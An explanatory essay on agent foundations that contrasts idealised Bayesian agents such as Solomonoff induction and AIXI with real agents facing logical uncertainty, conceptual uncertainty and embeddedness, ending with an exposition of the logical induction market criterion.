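# Logical uncertainty, conceptual uncertainty and embedding: what a real reasoning agent needs

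## What does the standard theory of rational agents assume?

Decision theory, economics and artificial intelligence share a model of rationality. An agent, which may be a person, a firm or a machine, assigns a probability to each way the world might be, revises those probabilities as evidence comes in, and takes the action that would give the best result on average. The mathematics of this model is well understood, and much formal work on intelligent machines starts from it. But no real agent can reason this way, because real agents have limited time to think, meet things they have no concept for, and are part of the world they are thinking about. Agent foundations, a small research field that grew out of concern about the safety of advanced AI, holds that a theory of real agents must account for all three facts.

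### Beliefs, choices and rewards

Take a cleaning robot that has not yet looked under the sofa. It gives probability 0.2 to dust there and 0.8 to a clean floor, and these starting probabilities are its prior. Its dust sensor beeps nine times in ten over dust and one time in ten over clean floor. Now the sensor beeps. Bayes's rule fixes how the robot should revise its belief in a hypothesis H on evidence E:

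$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

With dust as H and the beep as E, the numerator is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The denominator, the chance of a beep with or without dust, is 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. So the robot's probability for dust rises from 0.2 to 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69.

To choose an action, the robot also needs a utility, a number for how good each outcome is. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. If removing dust is worth 10 points and the trip under the sofa uses battery worth 4 points, the trip's expected utility was 0.2 × 10 − 4 = −2 before the beep and is 0.69 × 10 − 4 = 2.9 after it, so the robot should now go.

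AI researchers usually put these steps in a loop. At each turn the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number whose total the agent tries to maximize. For example, the robot rolls forward, then receives a picture from its camera and a score from its dust counter.

### A prior over every computable world

According to Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), the prevailing view among Bayesians is that rationality requires coherent probabilities and updating by Bayes's rule but does not constrain the prior. The prior contains the agent's assumptions about the world, and any such assumptions will work in some circumstances and fail in others.

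In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, proposed a way round this. Feed random bits to a universal computer U, a machine that can run any program, as if someone had written the program by flipping a coin. The Solomonoff prior of a string of observations x is the probability that the machine's output starts with x:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ starts with }x}2^{-|p|}$$

The sum runs over the programs p whose output starts with x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. Random coin flips produce a given 10-bit program with probability 1 in 1,024 and a given 20-bit program with probability about 1 in a million, so a simple explanation starts with far more weight than a complicated one. The agent then predicts by ordinary Bayesian updating. It discards every program that has failed to print the observations so far, and gives each possible next bit a probability proportional to the total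 weight of the remaining programs that print it.

Leike and Hutter (2015) recount in *On the Computability of AIXI* that, on data from any computable source, the predictions converge to the correct ones and the total number of errors is at most E + O(√E), where E is the number that a predictor who already knew the source would make. Sterkenburg proves a related bound for any Bayesian mixture, which is a weighted average of hypotheses. Suppose a predictor's loss is −log p whenever it gave probability p to what then happened. The mixture's total loss never exceeds that of hypothesis i by more than −log w(i), where w(i) is the hypothesis's prior weight. This is because the mixture's probability for a sequence is a sum that includes w(i) times hypothesis i's probability for it, so it cannot be smaller than that term. If a hypothesis takes 100 bits to write down and has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the agent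 loses at most 100 bits by not having known it from the start, however long it goes on predicting.

Anything that learns all computable patterns must itself be uncomputable, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the argument. If a computable predictor learned every computable pattern, we could run it and, at each step, write down a bit to which it gives probability one half or less. This procedure is mechanical, so the resulting sequence would be computable, yet the predictor would never converge on it, which contradicts the assumption.

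### AIXI

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, extended Solomonoff's idea from prediction to action in 2000 with an ideal agent named AIXI. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, k is the current turn, and m is the agent's last turn. The formula is easiest to read from the right.

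- Each q is a program that might be the environment. U runs q on the agent's actions, and the condition under the last sum keeps only the programs whose output matches one particular history: the observations and rewards received so far, followed by some imagined future ones. Each program that passes counts for 2 to the power of minus its length ℓ(q). The result is the weight of that history.
- The square bracket holds the total reward from now to the end of that history.
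- The alternating sums and maxima do the planning. Each sum averages over what the environment might send back, and each max supposes that the agent will then choose the best action available.
- The arg max at the front returns the action that starts the best plan.

When the agent has only one turn left, this calculation is the same as the one about the sofa, except that it uses every program instead of the two hypotheses about dust.

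No computer can evaluate the formula. The last sum covers infinitely many programs, and the agent must know what each one prints. Some programs run for ever without printing anything more, and no general procedure can identify them all. Running more programs for longer gives rising estimates of the weights, but never shows how far these are below the true values. Hutter described AIXI in 2012 as limit computable, which means that some algorithm's guesses eventually settle on the right answer, though nobody can tell when they have. In 2015 Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI with an unlimited lifetime, as originally defined, is not limit computable. Two features make it harder to compute. The agent may take either of two equally good actions, but establishing that they are equally good is hard, and the original definition of long-run value conditions on the agent surviving for ever. An agent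 is limit computable if it accepts any action within a small margin of the best and uses a different (recursive) definition of value.

Researchers in agent foundations give little weight to AIXI's uncomputability in itself. An ideal can guide practice even if it can't be reached, and Hutter points to a scaled-down approximation that learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man from rewards alone, without being told the rules. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) grants that if real agents faced the problem AIXI solves, general intelligence would reduce to approximating AIXI, but he objects that they face a different problem.

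### Where the robot parts company with the theory

The formula uses the output of every program q as if the agent could look it up. Such an agent has logical omniscience: it knows every logical consequence of what it believes. The probability axioms assume the same thing, since they require that logically equivalent statements get the same probability and that every theorem gets probability 1. The essay *Why I'm not a Bayesian* objects that no agent with bounded computing power can comply. Suppose a robot's map shows twenty stains, and the robot wants to know whether some route past all of them is shorter than forty metres. The map already determines the answer, but there are about 2.4 billion billion orders in which to visit the stains, and checking a billion of them a second would take 77 years. Cleverer methods can handle twenty stains, but they too become impractical on larger floors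 with many more. A sensible robot would answer "probably" and act on that, but under the axioms its probability must be 0 or 1. The robot has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows.

AIXI also starts with a complete hypothesis class, the set of possible worlds to which an agent gives some probability. Its sum includes every computable environment from the first turn, so it never meets a computable environment for which it has no hypothesis. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that Bayesian agents typically function well only if the true environment is in their class, but they consider this assumption rather weak when the class is this large. Sterkenburg is less comfortable with it, because it still assumes that nature is computable, which is hard to evaluate. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, AIXI is more powerful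 than the environments it considers, so the assumption fails in a world with a second AIXI, which is outside the first one's class.

The robot is much worse off because its memory has room for perhaps a few thousand hypotheses, all about floors, walls, furniture and dirt. If the household gets a cat, none of them describes it. Bayes's rule only moves probability among the hypotheses the robot already has, so no amount of evidence will lead it to "cat". It may instead become quite sure that an armchair moves around at night, because that hypothesis fits the evidence better than the others it has.

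The notation U(q, a₁..aₘ) contains the remaining idealisation. It assumes that the environment receives actions and returns observations and rewards, and that nothing else passes between it and the agent. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI "a Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's separation of mind from body, because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. Hutter invented AIXI, which suggests that this description, at least, is not in dispute. The robot's program, by contrast, runs on a computer in the room it is cleaning, so the robot can shut down its own program by mopping the power strip or pulling out the plug.

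A real agent's thinking also physically affects its environment. Soares illustrates this with a game in which an agent faces a box of ten prizes. The agent can take one prize, or crack the box open and take all ten. Working out how to crack it requires an enormous computation, and a thermometer in the box triggers the destruction of the prizes if the agent runs hot. The reward therefore depends on how much computing the agent did to choose its action. AIXI's formula can't represent this, because it assumes that only the agent's actions affect the environment.

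### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent called Alexei, who is playing a video game. He interacts with the game only through the screen and controller. He can hold a complete model of every game he might be playing in his head, so he is uncertain only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Alexei is a dualistic agent, and AIXI describes him well.

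Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. For Alexei the game is a function from button presses to pictures, and choosing means picking the input with the best output. Emmy has no such function. Which action she takes is one more fact about her environment, and since she will take only one, it is unclear what it means to say that the others would have turned out worse. She is also smaller than the world, so she cannot store even one fully detailed hypothesis about it, let alone a large collection to narrow down. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Emmy embedded and give four marks of them:

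- they have no well-defined input and output channels;
- they are smaller than their environment;
- they can reason about themselves and improve themselves;
- their parts are similar to the parts of the environment.

Demski and Garrabrant warn that these features overlap. For example, an agent can improve itself because it is made of parts. A world much larger than the agent may also contain copies of it, and then it is not obvious which outputs are "its own".

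The robot's three difficulties are also connected. The natural way to make Solomonoff's method practical is to consider only programs below a certain length that use at most t steps of computation per turn. Soares shows that such a predictor, if it is part of the world it predicts, assigns probability zero to its own existence. Running all those programs takes more than t steps per turn, so the world containing the predictor also takes more than t steps and is not among the programs it considers. An agent inside the world therefore has to reason under logical uncertainty about environments it cannot compute, and its list of hypotheses leaves out the true one.

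### The three requirements

A theory of real agents must therefore cover uncertainty about logic, uncertainty about concepts, and the agent's place inside its own world. "Logical uncertainty" and "embedded agency" are established terms, but "conceptual uncertainty" has no settled usage, and writers use various related labels. Here "conceptual uncertainty" means uncertainty about which concepts or hypotheses are fit to describe the world, including ones the agent has not thought of. Demski and Garrabrant write about ontological crises, in which an agent discovers that its model or its goal uses a different ontology (stock of objects, states and properties) from the real world's. The essay *Ontological Cluelessness* raises the possibility that humanity's whole set of basic categories, including physical law and consciousness, is inadequate for describing the cosmos.

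The requirements took shape over about six years. In 2013 and 2014 Rob Bensinger published a series of posts on the discussion site LessWrong about what he called naturalized induction. *Naturalized Induction* defines the task as building a method of prediction that treats itself, its data and its hypotheses as reducible to the physical things it believes in. Solomonoff induction is his standard example of a method that does not do this. *Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014) pictures it as two machines, Alice and Everett, that can affect each other only by printing bits on tapes. Bensinger observes that a volcano does not harm a robot by sending bad data to its sensors. Alice has no hypotheses that can represent this kind of harm, whether it comes from a volcano or from the falling anvil that the best-known version of the problem is named after.

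The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit group in Berkeley, California, turned the complaint into a research programme. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask which environments could contain a given algorithm, what a preference for simplicity would mean over that set, and how to score an agent inside it. Solomonoff had answered the corresponding questions for a predictor outside its environment. The agenda treats logical uncertainty as a separate topic and adds ontology identification, the problem of finding the things a goal mentions (atoms, say) in a world-model written in quite different terms. By the time *Embedded Agency* appeared, MIRI had one substantial result, logical induction, which is a method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements. Demski and Garrabrant still list logical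 uncertainty and ontological crises among the open problems, now as parts of the single subject of how an agent can model a world that contains it.

### Needing a capacity and needing a theory

The claim that a real agent must have certain capacities and the claim that researchers need a formal theory of those capacities require separate arguments. The first is hard to dispute, because a robot that cannot estimate the length of a route will never set off. The second does not follow from the first. People estimate sums before doing them, learn new concepts and avoid volcanoes without a formalism. An engineer could agree with everything Demski and Garrabrant write about Emmy and still expect training to produce the abilities Emmy needs.

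Soares and Fallenstein argue that theory is needed for safety. When a system's mistakes could be catastrophic, they say, its makers should understand exactly what problem it solves and why it can be expected to solve it, as well as seeing that it seems to work. They cite a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a search algorithm was given the task of making an oscillator. It turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The algorithm would not have found this solution on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant, and tests on such a board would have given no warning of it.

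Soares and Fallenstein use computer chess to illustrate the kind of theory they think is missing for agents in general. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because no move follows by necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised player that searches the tree of possible moves and backtracks. Nobody can build the full tree, but the idealised player shows what a practical chess program is approximating. Without that ideal, it would be hard to justify confidence in a rule of thumb. Soares and Fallenstein concede that working technology has often come before theory, and claim only that in safety-critical applications some of the theory has to come first.

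The chess analogy is useful for explaining what kind of theory they want, but it is weaker as evidence that such a theory is possible. Chess has exact rules and a clear boundary between the player and the board, and Emmy has neither. The argument also assumes that testing cannot provide the confidence that a theory would. Someone who rejects that assumption can agree that agents must meet all three requirements and still see no need for a formal theory of any of them.

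## Why does probability theory fail an agent with limited time to think?

Suppose someone offers a robot a bet on whether 8,051 is prime. It quickly checks that 2, 3, 5 and 7 do not divide the number. Roughly half of the numbers near that size that pass those four tests are prime, so if the robot has to stop there, 0.5 is a sensible probability. But the answer follows from arithmetic, so the axioms of probability allow only 1 or 0.

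### How the axioms lead to omniscience

Three axioms govern the probabilities of sentences. No probability is negative. A logical truth has probability 1. If two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. Now suppose that A entails B. Then A and not-B cannot both be true, so

$$P(A\text{ or not-}B)=P(A)+P(\text{not-}B)=P(A)+1-P(B)$$

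No probability is greater than 1, so P(A) ≤ P(B). In words, a claim can be no more probable than anything it entails.

If an agent is certain of the axioms of arithmetic, probability theory requires it to be certain of every theorem that follows from them, whether the proof takes two lines or ten thousand pages. The agent must also give probability 0 to every statement the axioms refute. Since 8,051 is 83 × 97, a robot that gives probability 0.5 to 8,051 being prime is irrational by this standard.

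Probability theory can't be repaired just by letting an agent be uncertain about one mathematical sentence and leaving the other rules unchanged. LessWrong's reference page *Logical Uncertainty* illustrates this with the googolth digit of pi (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros). Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.5 to the digit being odd and 0.5 to its being even. One of these statements is false, and a false mathematical statement, together with the axioms of arithmetic, entails everything, including that the agent will win a billion dollars. Since a claim can be no more probable than what it entails, the agent must assign a probability of at least 0.5 to winning the billion and should pay up to $500 million for the bet. A repaired theory must therefore specify which entailments an agent must respect, as well as which sentences it may be unsure of.

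Ordinary learning from evidence runs into the same trouble, because Bayes's rule uses P(E|H), the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the hypothesis is that a garden sprinkler runs on prime-numbered days and no others, and the robot sees it running on day 8,051. P(E|H) is 1 if 8,051 is prime and 0 if it isn't. 8,051 is not prime, so the observation refutes the hypothesis, but a robot that hasn't worked this out can't apply the rule. The cleaning robot didn't face this difficulty because it was given its sensor's error rates, but for most interesting hypotheses, somebody has to work out what they predict.

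### What a check is worth

Say the bet costs $4 and pays $10 if 8,051 is prime. The robot can also finish the job first, which means at most twenty more divisions, at a cost of $1 in time and electricity. If it bets at once, its expected gain is 0.5 × 10 − 4 = $1. If it checks first, it pays $1 for certain, then half the time it bets and clears $6, and half the time it walks away, for 0.5 × 6 − 1 = $2. An agent that knows the answer from the start sees quite different values:

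| | Credence 0.5 | Knows the number is prime | Knows it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet at once | $1 | $6 | −$4 |
| Check, then bet only if prime | $2 | $5 | −$1 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Checking is the best choice in the first column but not in the other two. In general, at credence p, betting at once is worth 10p − 4 dollars and checking first is worth 6p − 1, so checking is best when p is between 1/6 and 3/4. The axioms require p to be 0 or 1, and at either value checking wastes a dollar.

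The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. The robot's case fits this, since free checking would raise the value of the bet from $1 to $3. But Good's theorem is about evidence, and under the probability axioms a calculation provides none, because the agent already gives its result probability 1.

*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) gives an example in which an agent chooses a program to tell it whether a number n is prime, and is penalized for the program's running time. If the agent chooses after seeing n, the best program just prints the correct answer, "prime" or "not prime", and halts, so an omniscient agent would never choose a program that does any testing.

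L. J. Savage, whose 1954 axioms are the usual foundation for expected utility, raised this problem against his own theory in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). Someone who must risk money on a remote digit of pi can comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage's example is in one way worse than the robot's bet, because under the theory a sensible check has no value and an agent who sensibly declines to make one also counts as irrational.

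### Mercury's orbit

Garber argues in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) that this idealisation also distorts the theory of learning from experience, so ignoring mistakes in arithmetic is not harmless in the way that ignoring friction in physics can be. Garber starts from a puzzle raised by a fellow philosopher of science, Clark Glymour.

In 1915 Einstein argued for general relativity on the ground that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, a slow drift of the point closest to the Sun. Astronomers had known of the drift for more than half a century. Call it e and the theory h. Because Einstein was already certain of e, P(e) = 1, and so P(e|h) = 1 too. Bayes's rule then gives

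$$P(h\mid e)=\frac{1\times P(h)}{1}=P(h)$$

and the drift does nothing for the theory. Copernicus and Newton also relied on observations older than their theories, so if the calculation is right, some of the most admired arguments in science had no force. This is the problem of old evidence.

Garber separates two questions. The first is why the drift still counts as good evidence today, when everybody already knows about it. Garber thinks some version of the obvious answer will do, which is that the drift would raise the confidence of anyone who had not known about it. The harder question is how Einstein's confidence could have gone up in 1915. Garber's answer is that Einstein learned that year that h entails e. If Einstein had built the theory to fit Mercury from the beginning, he would have had nothing to discover, and his confidence would not have gone up. A logically omniscient physicist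 is always in that position, because they know all of a theory's consequences as soon as they think of it.

Garber also objects to a double standard in the axioms. Under them, it is irrational not to know the smallest prime above one million but perfectly rational not to know how many books are in the Library of Congress, even though most people would have to look up both.

### Weaker axioms

The earliest repair weakens the axiom about logical truths. In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), Hacking takes up Savage's digit of pi and proposes that people have to give probability 1 only to what they know to be a logical truth. The change fits the usual defence of the axioms, which is that an agent who breaks them will accept a set of bets that loses money however the world turns out. A bet that 8,051 is prime is certain to lose, but a bettor who has not factored the number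 can't see that and, on Hacking's view, is not being foolish. The problem of the billion dollars also goes away, because someone who is unsure which parity is false doesn't know that the false one entails a win.

Garber objects that tying the axioms to what a person knows leaves little of the mathematical structure that made probability theory useful. He also objects that it brings in the notion of knowledge, which philosophers find at least as troublesome as probability.

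Garber's own proposal keeps the axioms and changes the list of possible worlds. A scientist with a hypothesis h and some evidence e may not know whether h entails e. Garber treats "h entails e" as a single sentence with no internal structure, like "it is raining". A possible world is then any assignment of true and false to the three sentences, including logically impossible ones, so the axioms permit any probability for "h entails e". To give that sentence some of its proper meaning, Garber adds the rule that an agent certain of both h and "h entails e" must be certain of e. He then proves that this rule does not require the agent to be logically omniscient.

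In Garber's numerical example the scientist is certain of e and spreads belief over the remaining possibilities like this:

| | h entails e | h does not entail e |
|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The probability of h starts at 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. When the scientist works out that h entails e, the right-hand column, where h does not entail e, is ruled out and the probability of h rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. The old evidence e has confirmed the new theory h by ordinary Bayesian updating.

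This shows only that such a rise is possible, and Garber claims no more than that. With 0.1 and 0.3 in the top row and 0.3 and 0.3 in the bottom row, the starting probability of h is again 0.4, but the same discovery lowers it to 0.25. The formalism does not determine which table a scientist ought to have, and Garber leaves it to historians to find out whether Einstein's beliefs looked like the first one. The scientist must also still recognise every truth that follows from "and", "or" and "not" alone. That is easy with three sentences, but fifty sentences have over a thousand trillion combinations of true and false, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the work required in the worst case.

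Garber distinguishes a Bayesian "scientific robot", which processes all information in one universal language, from a Bayesian "hand-held calculator", which a scientist loads with the few sentences relevant to a problem. Garber gives up on the robot and defends the calculator. This is reasonable in the philosophy of science, where there is always a scientist to choose the sentences, supply the starting probabilities and notice when something has been proved. But relying on a scientist is the theory's most serious limitation for anyone building an agent. An autonomous agent has to do these jobs itself, and they involve most of the logical reasoning that the theory was supposed to describe.

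### Worlds in which 8,051 is prime

Philosophers call scenarios like Garber's odd assignments impossible worlds. Some mathematical falsehood holds in them, but they are treated as possible for the sake of the calculation. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) builds a decision theory on them. Its agent chooses a program instead of an action, and the agent's utility depends on both the program's output and the computing resources needed to run it. The agent may be unsure whether the output will be right and how long the program will take. Both are mathematical facts, so the theory has to include states in which a composite number counts as prime.

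In return, Halpern and Pass get a sensible account of the value of thinking. In one of their examples, a safe holds a secret number between 1 and 1,000, worth $1,000,000 to whoever learns it, and the lock has a combination of 40 binary digits. On the standard account, the agent should pay nothing for the first 20 digits, because they leave all thousand candidates for the secret exactly as probable as before. But the digits reduce the search from about a trillion combinations to about a million. Suppose that opening the safe is worth 10 points, as in their formal version, and that the agent has time for about a million tries. The hint raises its chance of success from one in a million to certainty. This raises the value of the attempt from about 0.00001 points to 10, so the hint is worth almost the full 10 points.

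The framework also explains some behaviour that looks irrational. If each item of evidence takes effort to absorb, an agent will stop reading once another item is unlikely to change its mind. Two such agents with slightly different starting beliefs can then start reading the same sequence of reports and reach opposite conclusions, because one stops before the stronger evidence arrives.

But impossible worlds have no built-in restrictions. If any set of sentences counts as a world, an agent can learn A, and that A implies B, without changing its belief in B. Halpern and Pass leave it to the agent's prior to determine which impossible states to take seriously and how much weight to give each. Their agent also compares programs by expected utility. They allow a penalty for programs that are hard to find, but not for the time spent comparing them. A real agent spends time on that too, and working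 out how much comparing is worthwhile would take more time.

### Omniscience as an ideal

Many philosophers would keep the axioms and treat them as a target. On this view, a good reasoner can still fall short of omniscience, but ought to become more coherent as time allows. In 1968 I. J. Good used the phrase "evolving probability" for probabilities that change through thought alone.

Garber considered a version of the view that coherence is an ideal for the agent to work towards, and found that it gives too little guidance. Suppose the agent discovers that h entails e. It must now set P(e|h) to 1 and restore coherence elsewhere as best it can, but it can do so by raising P(h), lowering it or leaving it alone, and the ideal does not favour any of these. In Einstein's case there is nothing to correct, because P(e|h) was already 1 before the discovery. Garber also worries that the theorems of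 probability would describe the agent only at the end of inquiry, and would be very little help in deciding what it should believe before then.

A different worry is whether an agent can approach the target at all. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) investigates this for agents whose language includes arithmetic. It starts from two conditions from Hilary Putnam. The language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, which takes at least arithmetic, and anyone who wants to use the probabilities should be able to find them, ideally by computation.

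In 1982, Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir devised a natural framework for assigning probabilities to sentences. Their language has the usual symbols of arithmetic and some empirical terms, such as a predicate for "the nth swan is white". Every arithmetical truth gets probability 1, and the probability that one of two incompatible sentences is true is the sum of their probabilities. The probability that some number has a given property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the numbers up to n has it.

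Mercier and colleagues show that no formula of arithmetic can define such a probability function. This is much stronger than showing that no computer can calculate it, because formulas built from addition, multiplication, "for every number" and "for some number" can define every computable function, every limit-computable one and many that are harder still. In the Gaifman–Snir framework, an arithmetical sentence has probability 1 exactly when it is true, so a formula that defined the probabilities would also define arithmetical truth. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic does that.

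Gaifman and Snir knew about the difficulty and proposed to call a probability function definable if a formula gives its values for simple empirical sentences, since those values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues reply that these sentences contain no arithmetic apart from the names of numbers, so the proposal drops the part of the language that made it rich. They trace the difficulty to the rule about limits. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true, a short calculation confirms each instance, any finite collection of instances has probability 1, and the rule gives the whole conjecture probability 1, whether or not a proof exists. An agent that followed the rule would know every truth of arithmetic, including those that cannot be proved from its axioms.

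A weaker framework only requires the agent to give probability 1 to sentences provable from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and to add the probabilities of two sentences to get the probability that either is true when the axioms prove that they cannot both be true. One way to build a probability function that meets these requirements is to go through all the sentences in order, accepting each one that is consistent with the axioms and everything accepted so far, and otherwise accepting its negation. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and the rest get 0, and a weighted average of several such lists gives values in between. The result is limit computable because an algorithm can assume that a sentence is consistent with the others until it finds a contradiction, then revise its list, and its verdict on each sentence eventually settles.

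Mercier and colleagues think this is of no practical use, because nobody can tell at any stage how far the current guess is from the final value. Statisticians rely on limits too, but they usually have some idea how fast their estimates converge. Mercier and colleagues also prove that no computable function satisfies the weaker rules, because such a function would yield an algorithm for a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

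A shorter argument shows that even a rough estimate is too much to ask:

1. Suppose an algorithm could estimate the probability of any sentence to within 1/4. A provable sentence has probability 1, so its estimate would be at least 3/4. A refutable sentence has probability 0, so its estimate would be at most 1/4.
2. By answering "yes" when the estimate is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise, the algorithm would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones. It could say anything about sentences that are neither.
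3. Now write a program D that applies this test to the sentence "D prints 0". (A program can contain a description of itself.) If the test answers "yes", D prints 1. If it answers "no", D prints 0.
4. D halts either way, and Peano arithmetic can prove what any halting program prints. If the test said "yes", the sentence is refutable. If it said "no", the sentence is provable. The test is wrong in both cases, so there is no such algorithm.

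No algorithm can keep its probabilities within 1/4 of a logically omniscient agent's on every sentence. This is awkward for the view that real agents approximate an omniscient one. An algorithm can still approximate those probabilities in the limit, as MIRI's logical inductors do, but a theory then has to explain what makes an agent's probabilities good after only a finite amount of computation.

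The theorems are about agents with opinions on every sentence of arithmetic. They are irrelevant to a robot that only asks about routes past twenty stains, or about numbers below a million, because a computer can settle those questions in principle. The $4 bet is enough to show that the robot's obstacle is how long the calculation takes.

### The computer as a black box

A practical Bayesian may object that this problem is small, because the robot only needs a probability for "if I run the testing program, the screen will show PRIME", not for "8,051 is prime". The claim about the screen is about a physical object, so the robot can treat its computer as it treats its dust sensor, as a device with unknown contents whose reliability it learns from experience. About half of such numbers have come up PRIME in the past, so the probability is 0.5. On this view, running the program is an experiment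 that costs $1, Good's theorem applies, and the axioms don't need to change.

This works for the bet. The robot gets the $2 and makes the right choice, using only orthodox reasoning. An engineer could decide how long a chess program should think in much the same way, from records of how often an extra second changes the move.

Treating the program as a black box works only if the robot doesn't know its code. Suppose the robot does know the code, and also knows that the processor makes an error once in a trillion runs. Its knowledge now implies, with near certainty, what the screen will show. The axioms again require a probability within a trillionth of 0 or 1, instead of the sensible 0.5. Halpern and Pass needed their impossible states because an agent that knows which program it is running can be unsure of the output only if it is unsure of some mathematics. To keep the 0.5 without violating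 the axioms, the robot would have to leave its knowledge of the code out of the calculation.

Understanding how programs work is often useful. Suppose one program tests whether a number is prime and another searches for factors. A robot that understands both knows that if the first shows NOT PRIME for 8,051, the second will find a factor, even if it has never run them on the same number. A robot that sees them only as black boxes has to discover the connection by trial, and again for every new pair of programs. It could instead start with a prior that already connects them correctly. But choosing that prior requires deciding how strongly a result about one calculation should affect beliefs about another that nobody has run, which is again the problem of logical uncertainty.

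## How can an agent assign probabilities to statements it has not yet proved?

In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. This seemed like a reason to be more confident in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs are only two apart. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out that probability theory does not determine how much more confident a mathematician should have become.

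Garrabrant and colleagues' theory keeps the traditional link between probabilities and bets. But only an omniscient agent can avoid every bet that is certain to lose. Hacking had already suggested a weaker requirement, and Garrabrant and colleagues found a precise one. Their agent may lose some bets, but no efficient betting strategy may win an unlimited amount from it while risking only a finite amount.

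### A market in sentences

The theory gets its proved facts from a theorem prover, which extends a finite list of sentences each day. Dₙ is the list on day n. For example, Dₙ could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. Every theorem gets onto the list eventually, but some take an extremely long time.

The agent's probabilities are prices. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and ℙₙ(φ) is the price at which the agent must buy or sell a share on day n. A probability of 0.5 is therefore an offer to trade at 50 cents. A "day" is one round of computation, and each round may be longer than the one before.

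A trader is a program that takes the day's number n and outputs a trading strategy, a formula that turns the prices up to and including that day's into orders to buy and sell. An efficient trader produces its formula in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n³. Unlike the hypotheses in Solomonoff's method, traders need not predict anything. A trader can make money from an inconsistency between two prices without determining which one is wrong.

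The formula must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in price produces only a tiny change in the order. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price, no price would stop it trading. A continuous strategy that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must neither buy nor sell at some price in between.

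Finally, the agent needs a way to value shares in sentences that nobody has settled. A plausible world on day n is any assignment of true and false to all sentences that agrees with the list Dₙ and respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". It can otherwise violate arithmetic. Until the list contains enough to refute it, "8,051 is prime" is true in some plausible worlds, much as in Garber's tables of possibilities.

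If Tᵢ is the trader's order on day i, then its holdings on day n are the sum of its orders so far, including the cash it has paid and received. The trader exploits the market if the set of all values that plausible worlds ever give to its holdings,

$$\Big\{\,\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})\Big)\;:\;n\ge 1,\ \mathbb{W}\text{ plausible on day }n\Big\},$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. Any computable sequence of prices that meets it is a logical inductor.

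Suppose the market keeps selling shares in "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents, and the proof appears on day 20. A trader that buys one share a day risks less than $10 before then and gains 50 cents a day forever afterwards, so it exploits the market. A gambler that keeps doubling its stakes doesn't count as exploiting the market, because its possible losses also grow without limit.

### One trader, a sentence and its negation

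Let φ be "the googolth digit of pi is odd". Suppose that on some day a share in φ costs 40 cents and a share in not-φ costs 45 cents. A trader can buy one of each for 85 cents. In every plausible world, exactly one of the two shares is worth $1, so the trader has made 15 cents without knowing anything about pi or waiting for a proof.

A continuous version of this trader adjusts its order to the size of the mistake. If s is the sum of the two prices, it buys 1 − s shares of each sentence, where a negative number means selling. Its profit for the day, in every plausible world, is

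$$(1-s)\times 1-(1-s)\times s=(1-s)^2.$$

At prices of 40 and 45 cents, the trader buys 0.15 of a share of each and makes 2.25 cents. At 50 and 60 cents, it sells 0.1 of a share of each and makes 1 cent. Its daily profit is (1 − s)², where s is the sum of the two prices in dollars, so it never loses money. If its total profit grew without limit, it would exploit the market. In a logical inductor the total must therefore stay finite, which is possible only if the sum of the two prices converges to $1.

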